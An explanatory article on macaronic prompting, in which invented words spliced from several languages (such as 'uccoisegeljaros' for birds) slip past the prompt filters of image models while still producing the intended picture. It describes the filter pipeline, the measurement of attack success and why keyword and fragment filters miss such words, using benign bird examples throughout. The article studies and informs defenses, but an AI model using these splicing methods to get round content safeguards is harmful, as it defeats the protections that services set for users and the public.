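# Macaronic and mixed-language prompts: how spliced words get past the safety filters of image models

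## What is a macaronic prompt, and what stands between it and a picture?

A macaronic prompt is a text instruction to an image model that contains invented words, each made by joining pieces of words for the same thing in two or more languages. Most readers take such a word for gibberish, but an image model may still draw the thing that the source words name. Companies that run image services commonly check the text of a request before generating an image, and a check that looks for forbidden words may find none in a macaronic prompt. Research on these prompts is part of the study of adversarial inputs, which people design to make a system do something its makers meant to prevent.

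The word "macaronic" seems to come from Padua, where *maccarona* was a kind of peasant dumpling. Tifi Odasi's *Macaronea*, a comic poem of 1488 or 1489, mixed Latin with Italian to mock the broken Latin of doctors and scholars. Imitators made the style fashionable over the next two centuries, and the word now covers almost any text that mixes languages. Millière (2022) applied the word to image models in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, which calls the technique "macaronic prompting".

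People also mix languages within a single word when they aren't trying to get past a filter. Millière gives the example of Pakistan, where speakers who move between Urdu and English attach Urdu suffixes to English nouns. Linguists call this lexical hybridization. A bilingual community understands its own hybrids, whereas the designer of a macaronic prompt wants a word that people will not recognise.

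### Three levels of mixing

Suppose someone wants a picture of a bird on a branch without writing "bird". They could translate the whole prompt, for instance into the German "ein Vogel auf einem Ast". Every word is in a German dictionary, the grammar is ordinary, and any translation program will recover the English.

Another option is to keep the English sentence and change one word, as in "a pájaro on a branch", where "pájaro" is Spanish for "bird". This is code-mixing, the use of whole words or phrases from more than one language in a sentence, and many bilingual people do it every day. Each word is still in some dictionary, but a program has to work out which language it belongs to.

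Languages can also be mixed within a single word. Millière combined the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds" into "uccoisegeljaros", a macaronic word that appears in no dictionary. A macaronic prompt can be that word alone or place it in plain English, as in "an uccoisegeljaros on a branch".

Results at one of these levels may not hold at the others. A filter trained on plenty of German may well stop the German sentence, but it may not stop a word that no German has ever written. Findings on translated and code-mixed prompts are therefore only indirect evidence about macaronic ones.

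### From prompt to picture

Imagine an image service that forbids pictures of birds, a rule chosen so that the example can be detailed without describing anything harmful. When a user types "a bird on a branch", the request goes through five stages.

**The prompt filter** checks the text before the service makes a picture. The simplest kind is a keyword list, which blocks any prompt containing a listed word, such as "bird", "sparrow" or "pigeon". A text classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It works on a numerical representation of the prompt, so it can in principle block "a small feathered animal that sings at dawn", which contains no listed word. Some services instead use a guard model, a language model trained to do this labelling for another system.

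Filters of this kind work fairly well on plainly worded prompts. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 such prompts for forbidden pictures in 14 categories and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model that anyone can download. With no filter, an average of 79.0% of prompts per category produced the forbidden picture. A keyword list cut that to 11.9%, and a text classifier to 17.0%. The team wrote the keyword list to suit its own prompts, so 11.9% overstates how well such lists work in general, but the drop explains why someone who wants a forbidden picture would disguise a word.

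**The tokenizer** runs once the filter has accepted the prompt. It cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that the model handles as single units, without checking whether the words exist. A common word like "bird" usually stays whole, while a rare or invented word breaks into several tokens.

**The text encoder** turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the embedding of "sparrow" is close to that of "bird" and far from that of "lorry".

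**The image generator** uses those numbers to guide how it draws the picture. In a diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. The starting noise differs each time, so the same prompt produces different pictures, perhaps an unmistakable robin on one try and an empty branch on the next.

**The output filter** checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In the bird-forbidding service, it would be an image classifier that detects birds. The downloadable version of Stable Diffusion includes a safety checker of this type, as *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) notes. A filter that checks only the picture does not process the prompt's language.

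The prompt filter and the image model process the same text separately. The filter may be a keyword list, which compares letters, or a classifier, which uses a representation learned in its own training. The image model uses a different tokenizer and represents the text with different numbers. A macaronic word is useful to an attacker only if the filter doesn't recognize it but the image model still draws the intended subject, such as a bird.

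Developers can also intervene between the two filters with concept removal, which changes an image model, or how it is run, so that it no longer draws a given thing. Concept removal doesn't refuse prompts. A user of the bird-forbidding service could type "a bird on a branch" and receive a picture of a branch. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) divides the methods into those that modify the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and those that leave the weights alone and steer each picture as it forms. The paper argues that both kinds reduce the forbidden thing to a single text embedding. If so, a removal aimed at "bird" may not cover a spliced word whose embedding lies somewhere else. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of concept removal in fast image models, advises developers to treat the technique as one part of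 a broader safety pipeline, since even a defended model can produce unsafe pictures for some prompts.

Commercial services follow roughly this order, with more checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first refuses requests that violate the company's policies. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all text and images going into the image generator and can stop the job. It also examines the finished picture. A macaronic prompt would therefore have to get past two checks on its text and one on the resulting picture.

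The middle stages are harder to map onto newer products. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded "natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that also handles text. Such a system may have no separate text encoder. The five-stage account fits DALL-E 2, the OpenAI model on which Millière tried most of his words, better than it fits current services.

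### Two conditions and two rates

To succeed against the bird-forbidding service, an adversarial prompt must get past the filter and still produce a picture of a bird. Zhang and colleagues similarly define an attack as a prompt that bypasses the safety filters while getting the model to generate the risky image.

A macaronic prompt has to pass the safety filter and still get the model to draw what the user wants. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy but useless. The word "bird" would produce an excellent bird, but not if the keyword list blocks it. The string "xqvtz" would pass any keyword list, but the picture could be of anything. The further a spelling drifts from real words, the less likely the filter is to catch it, but the less likely the model is to draw the intended subject. Macaronic prompting depends on finding spellings in between that meet both conditions.

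Each condition needs its own measure. The pass rate is the share of test prompts that a prompt filter lets through, whatever picture follows. The success rate is the share of test prompts that yield the forbidden picture within a stated number of tries. If a tester submits 100 spliced words, the filter accepts 90 and 30 of those produce a bird, the pass rate is 90% and the success rate 30%. In general:

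success rate = pass rate × share of accepted prompts that yield the forbidden picture

The success rate cannot exceed the pass rate, because a prompt must get through the filter to succeed, but it can be far lower. A headline about filters that "fail 90% of the time" can therefore be true even if the service rarely produces the intended picture.

The number of tries belongs in the definition because the generator is partly random. If a prompt always passes the filter and produces a bird in 30% of its pictures, the chance of at least one bird is 30% after one try, 51% after two and 97% after ten, assuming the tries are independent. Zhang and colleagues generate two pictures per prompt and count a success if either shows the forbidden content. A team that allowed ten would report a higher rate for the same prompts on the same model.

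Their unfiltered test also shows that the pass rate and the success rate can differ considerably even when prompts are undisguised. With no filter, 100% of the prompts passed, but only 79.0% succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts were in clear English, and the team had already discarded those that failed to give the intended picture on two newer models. A spliced word is harder for a model to interpret than a plain sentence, so there is little reason to expect its success rate to be close to its pass rate.

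On a commercial service, far more prompts can avoid being blocked than produce a violating picture. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had written to provoke violations. For Sunburst, one of the two models in that release, it reports that 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a violating picture that would have reached the user. Counting every unblocked prompt as a successful attack would put the success rate at 78% instead of about 1%.

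These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, with automated labels, and they do not separate prompts by language. They also cannot be used to work out the prompt filter's pass rate, because OpenAI counts blocked requests and blocked pictures in the same column. The release has since been superseded. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* (2026) dates it to 8 September 2026 and its successor, Images 2.6, to 4 November.

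The results varied widely by subject. For sexual content, only 10.4% of the prompts produced a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For political content, 90.4% produced a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. Preventing unsafe pictures therefore depends much more on blocking for some subjects than for others, and the risk from a prompt that gets past a filter differs by subject too.

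Part of the explanation may lie in what a service does with a prompt after accepting it. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* finds that, of two commercial image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies risky prompts to make the result safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or to let it through and produce something highly toxic. Even at the same pass rate, the two models' images would therefore differ in how harmful they are. If the service that forbids birds silently rewrote an accepted request for a bird to produce a picture of a squirrel, the attack would fail without any filter reporting a block.

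Published studies rarely use the terms "pass rate" and "success rate" in just these senses, so readers need to check what each figure counts. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports a "bypass rate" of 96.3% across five image-generation systems. Its prompts are in ordinary English and describe everyday scenes that have an offensive meaning in one part of the world. An item counts when it evades both the text filter and the image filter, so the measure is stricter than a pass rate. It is still not a success rate, because an item whose picture lacked the offensive detail would also count.

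## Why does an image model draw birds for a word that no language contains?

Nobody designed the first nonsense words known to work on an image model. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" made DALL-E 2 draw birds. They concluded that the model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary.

Daras and Dimakis found the phrase in DALL-E 2's garbled writing. When asked for a picture with words in it, the model usually produced letters that spelled nothing, and they used those letters as new prompts. The prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" produced a picture with garbled subtitles. A word from them, "Vicootes", produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers might have been talking about birds that interfered with their crop. Garbled text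 from a picture of two whales discussing food produced pictures of seafood.

Few of the strings were dependable. The bird phrase was the best and worked in several artistic styles, although it sometimes produced flying insects instead of birds. A longer string that was supposed to mean "bugs" produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When Daras and Dimakis joined the two strings with the English word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. Other garbled text produced unrelated pictures, and the researchers stress that finding robust examples took a lot of experimentation.

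Millière points out that "Apoploe" combines the beginnings of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names for the swift and weaver families of birds. If the tokenizer produces the same opening tokens for the nonsense phrase as for these names, the phrase may evoke birds because it contains pieces of real bird names. Millière suggests that this explains at least part of the effect, and he considers the term "hidden vocabulary" possibly misleading.

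The two accounts are compatible. Daras and Dimakis conjecture that the embedding of their phrase lies near that of "bird", and shared tokens would be one reason for this. They searched their strings for misspelled words from other languages and found none, but a zoological family name is easy to overlook. Neither paper tests its explanation, for example by changing the opening letters to see whether the birds disappear.

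### Words spliced on purpose

If pieces of real words are enough, people can combine them deliberately instead of waiting for a model to do so by accident. Millière made "uccoisegeljaros" (ucc + oise + gel + jaros) from the words for "birds" in Italian (*uccelli*), French (*oiseaux*), German (*Vögel*) and Spanish (*pájaros*). He gave it to DALL-E 2 as the whole prompt, and the sample pictures show birds.

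He did the same for nine other concepts. Four of the words show the pattern:

| Meaning | Macaronic word | Source words |
|---|---|---|
| butterfly | farpapmaripterling | *farfalla* (Italian), *papillon* (French), *mariposa* (Spanish), *Schmetterling* (German) |
| lizard | eidelucertlagarzard | *Eidechse* (German), *lucertola* (Italian), *lagarto* (Spanish), *lézard* (French) |
| rabbit | coniglapkaninc | *coniglio* (Italian), *lapin* (French), *Kaninchen* (German) |
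| plane | avflugzereo | *avion* (French) or *avión* (Spanish), *Flugzeug* (German), *aereo* (Italian) |

Millière says he did not hand-pick the pictures he prints for these words, and he describes them as highly consistent. The list also includes "feuerpompbomber" for a firefighter and words for two abstract ideas, education and exasperation. Some of the words resemble English more than others. The lizard word ends in "zard", as "lizard" does, so English captions may have contributed to that result. But "feuerpompbomber" contains the English word "bomber", which ought to make the model more likely to draw aircraft.

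The splices don't have to follow the tokenizer's cuts. Millière cut the four bird words at arbitrary points to make "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", and reports that both worked as well as the first splice. An attacker can therefore make such words with a dictionary, without knowing the tokenizer.

English sentences can also contain macaronic words. "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber" is a prompt for a butterfly landing on a firefighter, and "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" is a prompt for a lizard eating a butterfly. Millière reports "some success" with such prompts but gives no count. The English words supply the grammar, so a reader can tell that one thing is eating another in the second prompt, but most people would struggle to identify either animal.

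Splicing also works within a single language. One researcher combined English words with similar meanings to make "creepooky" (creepy and spooky), "happeerful" (happy and cheerful) and "lovssionate" (loving and compassionate), then used each in a phrase such as "A very creepooky person". People can often guess what these words mean, so they don't hide a prompt's meaning well. But they suggest that the effect comes from joining fragments with related meanings, and that using several languages mainly hides the result from people.

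### The same words on a second model

Millière also tried his words on DALL-E mini, which has little in common with DALL-E 2 despite its name. It doesn't use diffusion, its training data is different, and its tokenizer can split the same word in different places. Many of the macaronic words still worked, which is fairly good evidence that they don't depend on a quirk of one system.

Other words produced the wrong images. "Farpapmaripterling", which gave butterflies on DALL-E 2, gave mushrooms on DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling", a different splice of much the same material, gave butterflies on both. "Voiscellpajaraux" and the lizard word both produced houses. Someone who wanted a picture of a bird from an unfamiliar model would therefore have to try several spellings, with no obvious way to predict which would work.

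Some words worked only on DALL-E 2, and none seemed to work only on DALL-E mini. Millière conjectures from this that larger models with more training data may be more susceptible, because they would have learned stronger links between word fragments and pictures in more languages. The idea is reasonable, but two models can't establish a trend, especially when they differ in design, data and tokenizer as well as size. He had also presented the words as ones that worked on DALL-E 2, so the comparison was unlikely to find any that worked only on DALL-E mini.

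### Words that only sound right

The houses may have a different explanation. Besides macaronic prompting, Millière describes "evocative prompting", which uses invented words that resemble a category of words but don't necessarily contain part of any particular one. Made-up medicine names such as "vacyloraxin" produce images associated with medicines, and invented Latin names in the two-word style biologists use for species produce images of living things.

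Invented place names behave similarly. "Woldenbüchel" produced what look like German or Austrian villages, and "Valtorigiano" produced old Italian towns. "Beaussoncour" produced French imagery on both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, but DALL-E 2 drew views of a historic town and DALL-E mini drew something like seventeenth-century portraits.

"Voiscellpajaraux" also looks French, and Millière says the houses that DALL-E mini drew for it look French. He suggests that the smaller model may have responded to the overall look of the word, while DALL-E 2 responded to the bird fragments inside it. Both influences may also be involved in "Apoploe vesrreaitais", whose two Latin-looking words resemble a species name. That form alone might suggest an organism, and the opening letters might narrow it to a bird, but no experiment has separated the two influences.

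Adding fragments of real words gives more control over the image. On DALL-E 2, "cutiosus adorablensis" produced cute mammals, "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals and "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects. English speakers can easily decode these names, so they hide little. Without such fragments, evocative words give no reliable way to choose the subject. Someone who wanted a bird from the service that forbids them could invent a Latin name and get a beetle. Millière regards evocative words as the lesser threat.

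People also attach somewhat predictable meanings to words that don't exist, according to psycholinguistic research cited in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024). Matsuhira and colleagues aim to generate images that match those intuitions, for uses such as inventing brand names.

### How the tokenizer makes fragments

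The version of CLIP behind DALL-E 2 split text, including spliced words, into smaller pieces using byte pair encoding, a method that Philip Gage published in 1994 for compressing data. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch later adapted it to help translation programs with rare words.

The method starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often. Take a tiny collection of text in which "bird" occurs six times, "birch" three times and "third" twice:

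| Step | Most frequent neighbours | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + r, 11 times | ir |
| 2 | b + ir, 9 times | bir |
| 3 | bir + d, 6 times | bird |

If the process stops there, "bird" is a single token, "birch" becomes bir + c + h and "third" becomes t + h + ir + d. The tokenizer then applies the same list of joins to any text it receives, so it would cut the invented word "birdir" into bird + ir. A real tokenizer works the same way, but with tens of thousands of joins performed on a vast amount of text, so common words stay whole while invented ones break up.

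The tokens for "uccoisegeljaros" might be ucc + oise + gel + jaros. This illustrative split divides the word by the language each piece came from, but CLIP's tokenizer may split it differently.

### How a fragment comes to mean "bird"

The tokens have no meaning until training supplies one. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two parts, a text encoder and an image encoder, which turn captions and pictures into embeddings of the same kind. Training compares every caption in a batch with every picture in it. For caption *i*, it reduces the quantity

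loss = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / τ) ]

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between caption *i* and picture *j*, measured by the angle between their embeddings, and τ controls how sharply the comparison separates close matches. The loss falls when a caption moves closer to its own picture and further from the others. A corresponding term does the same for each picture and the captions.

The captions in this procedure do not have to be in English. German captions containing "Vogel" and Spanish captions containing "pájaro" both move towards pictures of birds, so the two words end up near each other without a dictionary linking them. In *MuLan*, Xing, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call this image-centred alignment and find that it works well. They connected different multilingual text encoders to the image generator of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored how closely the pictures matched prompts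 in five languages other than English. Two encoders that had aligned languages through shared pictures scored 36.1 and 37.8, while three that had aligned them through translated sentences scored between 33.2 and 34.7.

Data scraped from the web include many foreign-language captions. *AltDiffusion* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures that developers used in training Stable Diffusion. One part of the collection has 2.32 billion English captions, and another has 2.26 billion captions in more than 100 other languages. OpenAI has not published the training data for CLIP or DALL-E 2, so we can only infer which languages they contain. Millière says that collections scraped from the web often contain several languages even when nobody meant to include them.

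How much a model learns from such captions differs greatly between languages. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) prompted image models in seven languages for pictures of simple things such as a dog, an aeroplane and a face. The correctness and consistency of the pictures varied considerably with the model and the language.

Xing and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a CLIP text encoder, untranslated prompts in several languages and scored how well the pictures matched them. English prompts scored 39.6, French and Spanish 34.2, German 31.9 and Italian 31.8. Korean, Arabic and Russian scored between 23.0 and 24.6. A model of this generation thus handled the four languages that Millière combined in "uccoisegeljaros" moderately well, despite its English focus. Millière suggests that pieces of lesser-known languages would make a word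 still harder for people to decipher, but they would probably also lead Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw fewer birds.

### How the fragments combine

A single fragment rarely identifies anything. The letters "gel" occur in *Vogel*, but also in "angel" and "bagel". "Oise" occurs in *oiseaux* and in "turquoise", and "ucc" occurs in *uccelli* and in *zucca*, the Italian for pumpkin. Only "jaros" is fairly distinctive. The whole word works better than its parts because birds are almost the only thing the fragments have in common.

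Averaging the embeddings of several word fragments can produce one closer to "bird" than any of the fragments is. Suppose that each of four fragments has an embedding with two components of length 1, one in the direction of "bird" and the other in a stray direction of its own (towards angels, turquoise, pumpkins and so on). Suppose too that the stray directions are at right angles to one another and to "bird". The similarity between a single fragment and "bird", measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. Averaging the four embeddings leaves the bird component at length 1, but the stray components shrink to a combined length of ½ because they point in different directions. The similarity to "bird" therefore rises to about 0.89.

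A text encoder passes the tokens through many layers, and in each layer the numbers for a token change according to the tokens around it, so the result is not a plain average. For example, "bank" has different representations after "river" and after "savings". The same process can strengthen a meaning that several neighbouring fragments share, but it can also fail to do so, which may be why a splice for butterflies produced mushrooms.

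Matsuhira and colleagues measured what Stable Diffusion does with an embedding that lies between two concepts. They made 1,000 pairs of nouns drawn at random from a list of 1,000. For each pair, they mixed the embeddings of the two prompts in a chosen proportion and generated ten pictures from the mixture. When the nouns were mixed equally, 62.1% of the pairs gave at least two pictures showing both things together. "Calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, and "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider. The percentage rose to 86.2% when they also counted pairs where some pictures showed one noun and some showed the other. Across all the proportions, from one part in ten to nine in ten, the two percentages were 38.9% and 47.1%.

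So the generator can usually make a picture from an embedding that lies between those of actual prompts, and the picture tends to reflect the concepts nearby. If mixing two unrelated concepts produces an armoured spider, mixing four fragments that are all associated with birds should produce a bird. The claim about birds is an inference, because the team mixed the embeddings of real nouns directly and never passed a spliced word through the encoder.

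The order of the fragments may matter little. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) reviews earlier work which found that models like CLIP often treat a caption as a loose collection of words and barely distinguish captions that use the same words in a different order. If they treat fragments of words the same way, that would help explain why Millière could rearrange the pieces of his bird word and still get birds. It would be a weaker explanation for splices that cut across token boundaries. Those may work because tokenization still leaves enough usable pieces ("voiscellpajaraux" keeps "pajar" almost intact), or because web captions are full of misspellings and the encoder has learned to handle them.

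### How far Millière's results reach

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it looks from the pictures. Millière used only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which share an alphabet and many word roots. He judged the pictures by eye and reports no success rate for any word, so it's impossible to say whether "uccoisegeljaros" yields a bird in 95% of pictures or in 60%, or how many splices he tried and dropped. Success rates were measured only in later studies. Millière calls his experiments preliminary and says it is hard to predict how a given model will respond to a given word.

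He also didn't look inside the encoder. A direct test would compare the embedding of "uccoisegeljaros" with that of "birds", then remove one fragment of the made-up word at a time and measure how far its embedding moves.

Tran and Rossetto come closer to such a test, though their spelling changes are much smaller than a splice. They altered 190 English search queries in several ways, including typing errors and changes of case and punctuation. They then used seven versions of CLIP to rank about a million still images from a collection of web videos for each original and altered query. They compared each altered query's ranking with the original's using an instability score, which is 0 when the rankings are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge, with the top places counting most.

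The study's statistical model estimated a baseline instability of 0.568 across all kinds of alteration. Spelling and punctuation changes caused less instability than rephrasing the query or cutting it down to keywords. In that sense, the encoders are fairly tolerant of mangled words, which fits what Millière saw.

The team then asked whether the rankings changed more than the embeddings did. Its "brittleness" index divides instability by the distance that the query's embedding has moved, after adjusting for the scale of each model:

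brittleness = log (instability × average distance between different queries ÷ distance moved by this query)

By this measure, the most trivial edits came out worst. Adding a full stop to the end of a query barely moves its embedding but noticeably reorders the results. Spliced words may be unpredictable partly for the same reason. If a full stop can change which pictures come first, swapping two fragments could plausibly turn a mushroom into a butterfly. The comparison is loose because Tran and Rossetto searched for existing pictures rather than generating new ones, and a word spliced from four languages is a far larger change than a typing error.

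### Text encoders since CLIP

Image models no longer rely on CLIP alone. Google's Imagen, also from 2022, took its text representation from a language model. Daras and Dimakis wondered whether it would have a hidden vocabulary too. Later versions of Stable Diffusion added T5, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing stretches of text. Other developers have since used the kind of large language model that powers chatbots. Some newer systems, such as GPT-4o, may have no separate text encoder.

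CLIP learns words from the pictures they accompany, whereas T5 and most language models learn them from other words. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026) compares four encoders by using each to find similar captions and then comparing the pictures paired with those captions. CLIP and another encoder trained on captioned pictures returned visibly better matches than encoders without that training. A generator that uses T5 therefore has to learn more of the connection between text and pictures itself.

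The mechanism behind macaronic words makes it hard to predict how well they would work on such a model. The tokenizer still cuts unknown words into pieces, but in different places, so a word that works with CLIP may be split into less useful pieces. A language model has also seen much more foreign text than CLIP has, and it might work out "uccoisegeljaros" much as a reader of Italian, French, German and Spanish could, which would make spliced words more effective. But if the generator was trained only on English captions, it may fail to draw what an Italian fragment means even when the language model reads it correctly.

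Studies of ordinary foreign words offer support for both possibilities. Xing and colleagues also gave their untranslated prompts to PixArt-α, an image model with a T5 encoder. These are the scores for the five languages that Millière used:

| Prompt language | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (CLIP) | PixArt-α (T5) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39.6 | 39.0 |
| French | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| Spanish | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| German | 31.9 | 36.8 |
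| Italian | 31.8 | 36.0 |

PixArt-α, which uses T5, loses between 0.8 and 3.0 points when the prompt is not in English, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses CLIP, loses between 5.4 and 7.8. If the effect of spliced words depends on how well a model handles their source languages, PixArt-α should be at least as susceptible as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two models also differ in their generators and training pictures, though, so the table can't show that T5 is the reason. Outside these languages the advantage mostly disappears, and PixArt-α scores lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Chinese, Japanese, Hindi, Korean and Arabic.

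Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Xing and colleagues connected the generator of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to three multilingual encoders trained on text alone, including the language model LLaMA 2 and a multilingual version of T5. They trained only a small connecting part, on English captions alone. The systems failed completely on prompts in other languages. The encoders had learned those languages, but only their English representations had become linked to pictures. PixArt-α also has a text-only encoder but handles French well, so this doesn't happen in every such model, though the comparison doesn't explain why.

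Models built directly on a language model show a milder form of the problem. In *NeoBabel*, Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) scored several of these models from 0 to 1 on how well their pictures followed long descriptions in six languages. Janus Pro scored 0.84 in English, 0.68 in French and 0.12 in both Hindi and Persian. The larger version of BLIP3-o fell from 0.80 in English to 0.61 in French and 0.50 in Hindi. The team attributes such drops to training on English picture data, even though the underlying language models are multilingual. Its own model, also called NeoBabel, was trained on captions in all six languages and scored between 0.63 and 0.75 in each.

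Derakhshani and colleagues also tested code-mixing. They translated half of each English prompt into another language and compared the resulting picture with the one for the all-English prompt. NeoBabel's pictures had an average similarity of 0.82 when the English half came first and 0.81 when it came second. The five other systems scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Even two pictures from the same English prompt would differ somewhat, so these figures are better for comparing models than for measuring the effect of mixing. They indicate that training on captions in several languages makes a model better at following mixed prompts. If the same holds inside a word, which nobody has shown, then training models to serve speakers of more languages would also make them better at drawing from spliced words.

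English grammar seems to help language models too. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) finds that they answer questions in mixed-language text better when English supplies the grammar. Millière's sentences are likewise English except for one or two invented words. But the 2026 study tested question answering, and its text mixed real words and phrases.

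A language-model encoder does tolerate small spelling changes better than most. Of the seven versions of CLIP that Tran and Rossetto tested, the one that encodes text with Llama 3, a language model from Meta, was among the most stable and least brittle. So was a version deliberately trained on altered spellings, so a language model isn't the only way to gain that tolerance. An image model with a more tolerant encoder might draw the same bird from many different splices, where one with an older encoder would draw a bird from one spelling and a house from the next.

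*MacPrompt* (2026) reports that spliced words can still work on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on two commercial services, but these systems differ in many ways besides their encoders.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given the same macaronic words to image models that differ only in the text encoder, so it is unknown whether the move to T5 and full language models has made such words more or less effective. Xing and colleagues have already attached a range of encoders to the same Stable Diffusion generator. Running Millière's bird and butterfly words through each version and counting the pictures that show the intended animal would answer the question for that generator. It would also provide success rates for his words, which have been missing since 2022.

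## Why does a prompt filter miss the word?

A keyword filter blocks only the strings its author thought to list. An English list that includes "bird" stops "a bird on a branch", but not "ein Vogel auf einem Ast" or "an uccoisegeljaros on a branch".

English synonyms alone can defeat a keyword list. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) tested one on prompts, half of them safe and half explicitly naming something forbidden. The list classified 89.5% of them correctly. When a language model replaced each forbidden word with a synonym, accuracy fell to 48.2%, slightly below chance. The safe prompts were the same in both tests, so the share of unsafe prompts that the list caught fell by about 83 percentage points.

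### Longer lists

The obvious fix is to add words from other languages to the filter's list. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a large translation project at Meta, includes lists of toxic words in 200 languages, averaging 271 entries per language, with a median of 143. A bird list on the same scale would contain "uccelli", "oiseaux", "Vögel" and "pájaros", and would stop most translated and code-mixed prompts for birds.

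Word lists of the kind filters use are seldom exhaustive, according to *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), and may include several forms of one word while missing forms of another. An Italian list might have "uccelli" (birds) but not "uccellini" (little birds).

A spliced word gets past even a complete list. *Nollywood* (2024) explains that ETOX, the program that applies Meta's lists, counts a listed word only when spaces or punctuation set it off. "Uccoisegeljaros" is a single word that is not on the list, so ETOX would not count it. A program that looked for listed words inside longer ones would catch "birdsong" and "songbirds", but it would still miss "uccoisegeljaros", which contains none of its four source words in full. It would also block many unrelated words by accident, because "owl" is in "bowl" and "hen" is in "kitchen". In 1996, AOL's profanity filter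 stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because of four letters in the town's name.

Matching whole words avoids that problem, but many words have more than one meaning. A filter that blocks "crane" to stop pictures of birds will also block pictures of building sites. *MuTox* (2024) checked Meta's lists against human judgements of transcribed speech. Of the 110 English entries that matched anything, 51 had a precision of 0.4 or lower, meaning that at least 60% of their matches were false alarms. Mild insults such as "stupid" did worst.

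Commercial image services have made both kinds of mistake. The Intercept (2023) reported that Midjourney refused a clinical data analyst who wanted a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend who studies the organ. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot blocked both "pro-choice" and the misspelling "pro choce", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. Somebody presumably noticed the misspelling and added it to a list, and such a list can keep growing indefinitely as new variants turn up.

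### Why nobody can list the splices

A service might try to get ahead by listing every splice before anyone uses it. Take the source words of "uccoisegeljaros" without capitals or accents: vogel, uccelli, oiseaux and pajaros. A five-letter word contains four pieces of two letters, three of three letters, two of four and one of five, so "vogel" has 10 pieces of at least two letters. Each of the seven-letter words has 21. Four pieces can stand in 24 different orders. The number of ways to join one piece from each word is therefore

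10 × 21 × 21 × 21 × 24 = 2,222,640

The total counts some spellings more than once, since a piece like "el" is in both "vogel" and "uccelli". Nobody has measured how many of the strings evoke birds. Many probably don't. For example, "elliauar" (el + li + au + ar) contains very little that an image model could link to birds.

A computer can easily store two million strings, but the rule that generates them is arbitrary. Of the three bird words that Millière reports as working equally well, only "uccoisegeljaros" follows it. "Oisvogajaro" has no Italian piece, and "voiscellpajaraux" takes two pieces from the French word and a single letter from the German one. Adding the Portuguese "pássaros" as a fifth source raises the count to about 311 million. The service would then have to repeat the process for the singular forms, and for sparrows, pigeons and penguins.

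### Matching fragments

Instead of listing whole splices, the filter could block any prompt that contains a fragment of one of the bird words, say four consecutive letters. The number of splices this catches depends on the length of the fragment.

With a four-letter rule, a splice escapes only if all its pieces have two or three letters. "Vogel" has 7 such pieces and each of the other words has 11, so at most 7 × 11 × 11 × 11 × 24 = 223,608 of the 2,222,640 splices escape, or about 10%. The true figure is a little lower because letters on either side of a join sometimes form a blocked fragment by chance. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

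| Shortest fragment blocked | Splices that escape, at most | Innocent words and names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 0% | art, island, rose |
| 3 letters | 1% | beautiful, angel, yellow |
| 4 letters | 10% | noise, tortoise, success, pajamas, Rousseau |
| 5 letters | 33% | vermicelli, Botticelli |
| whole source words only | 78% | anyone called Vogel |

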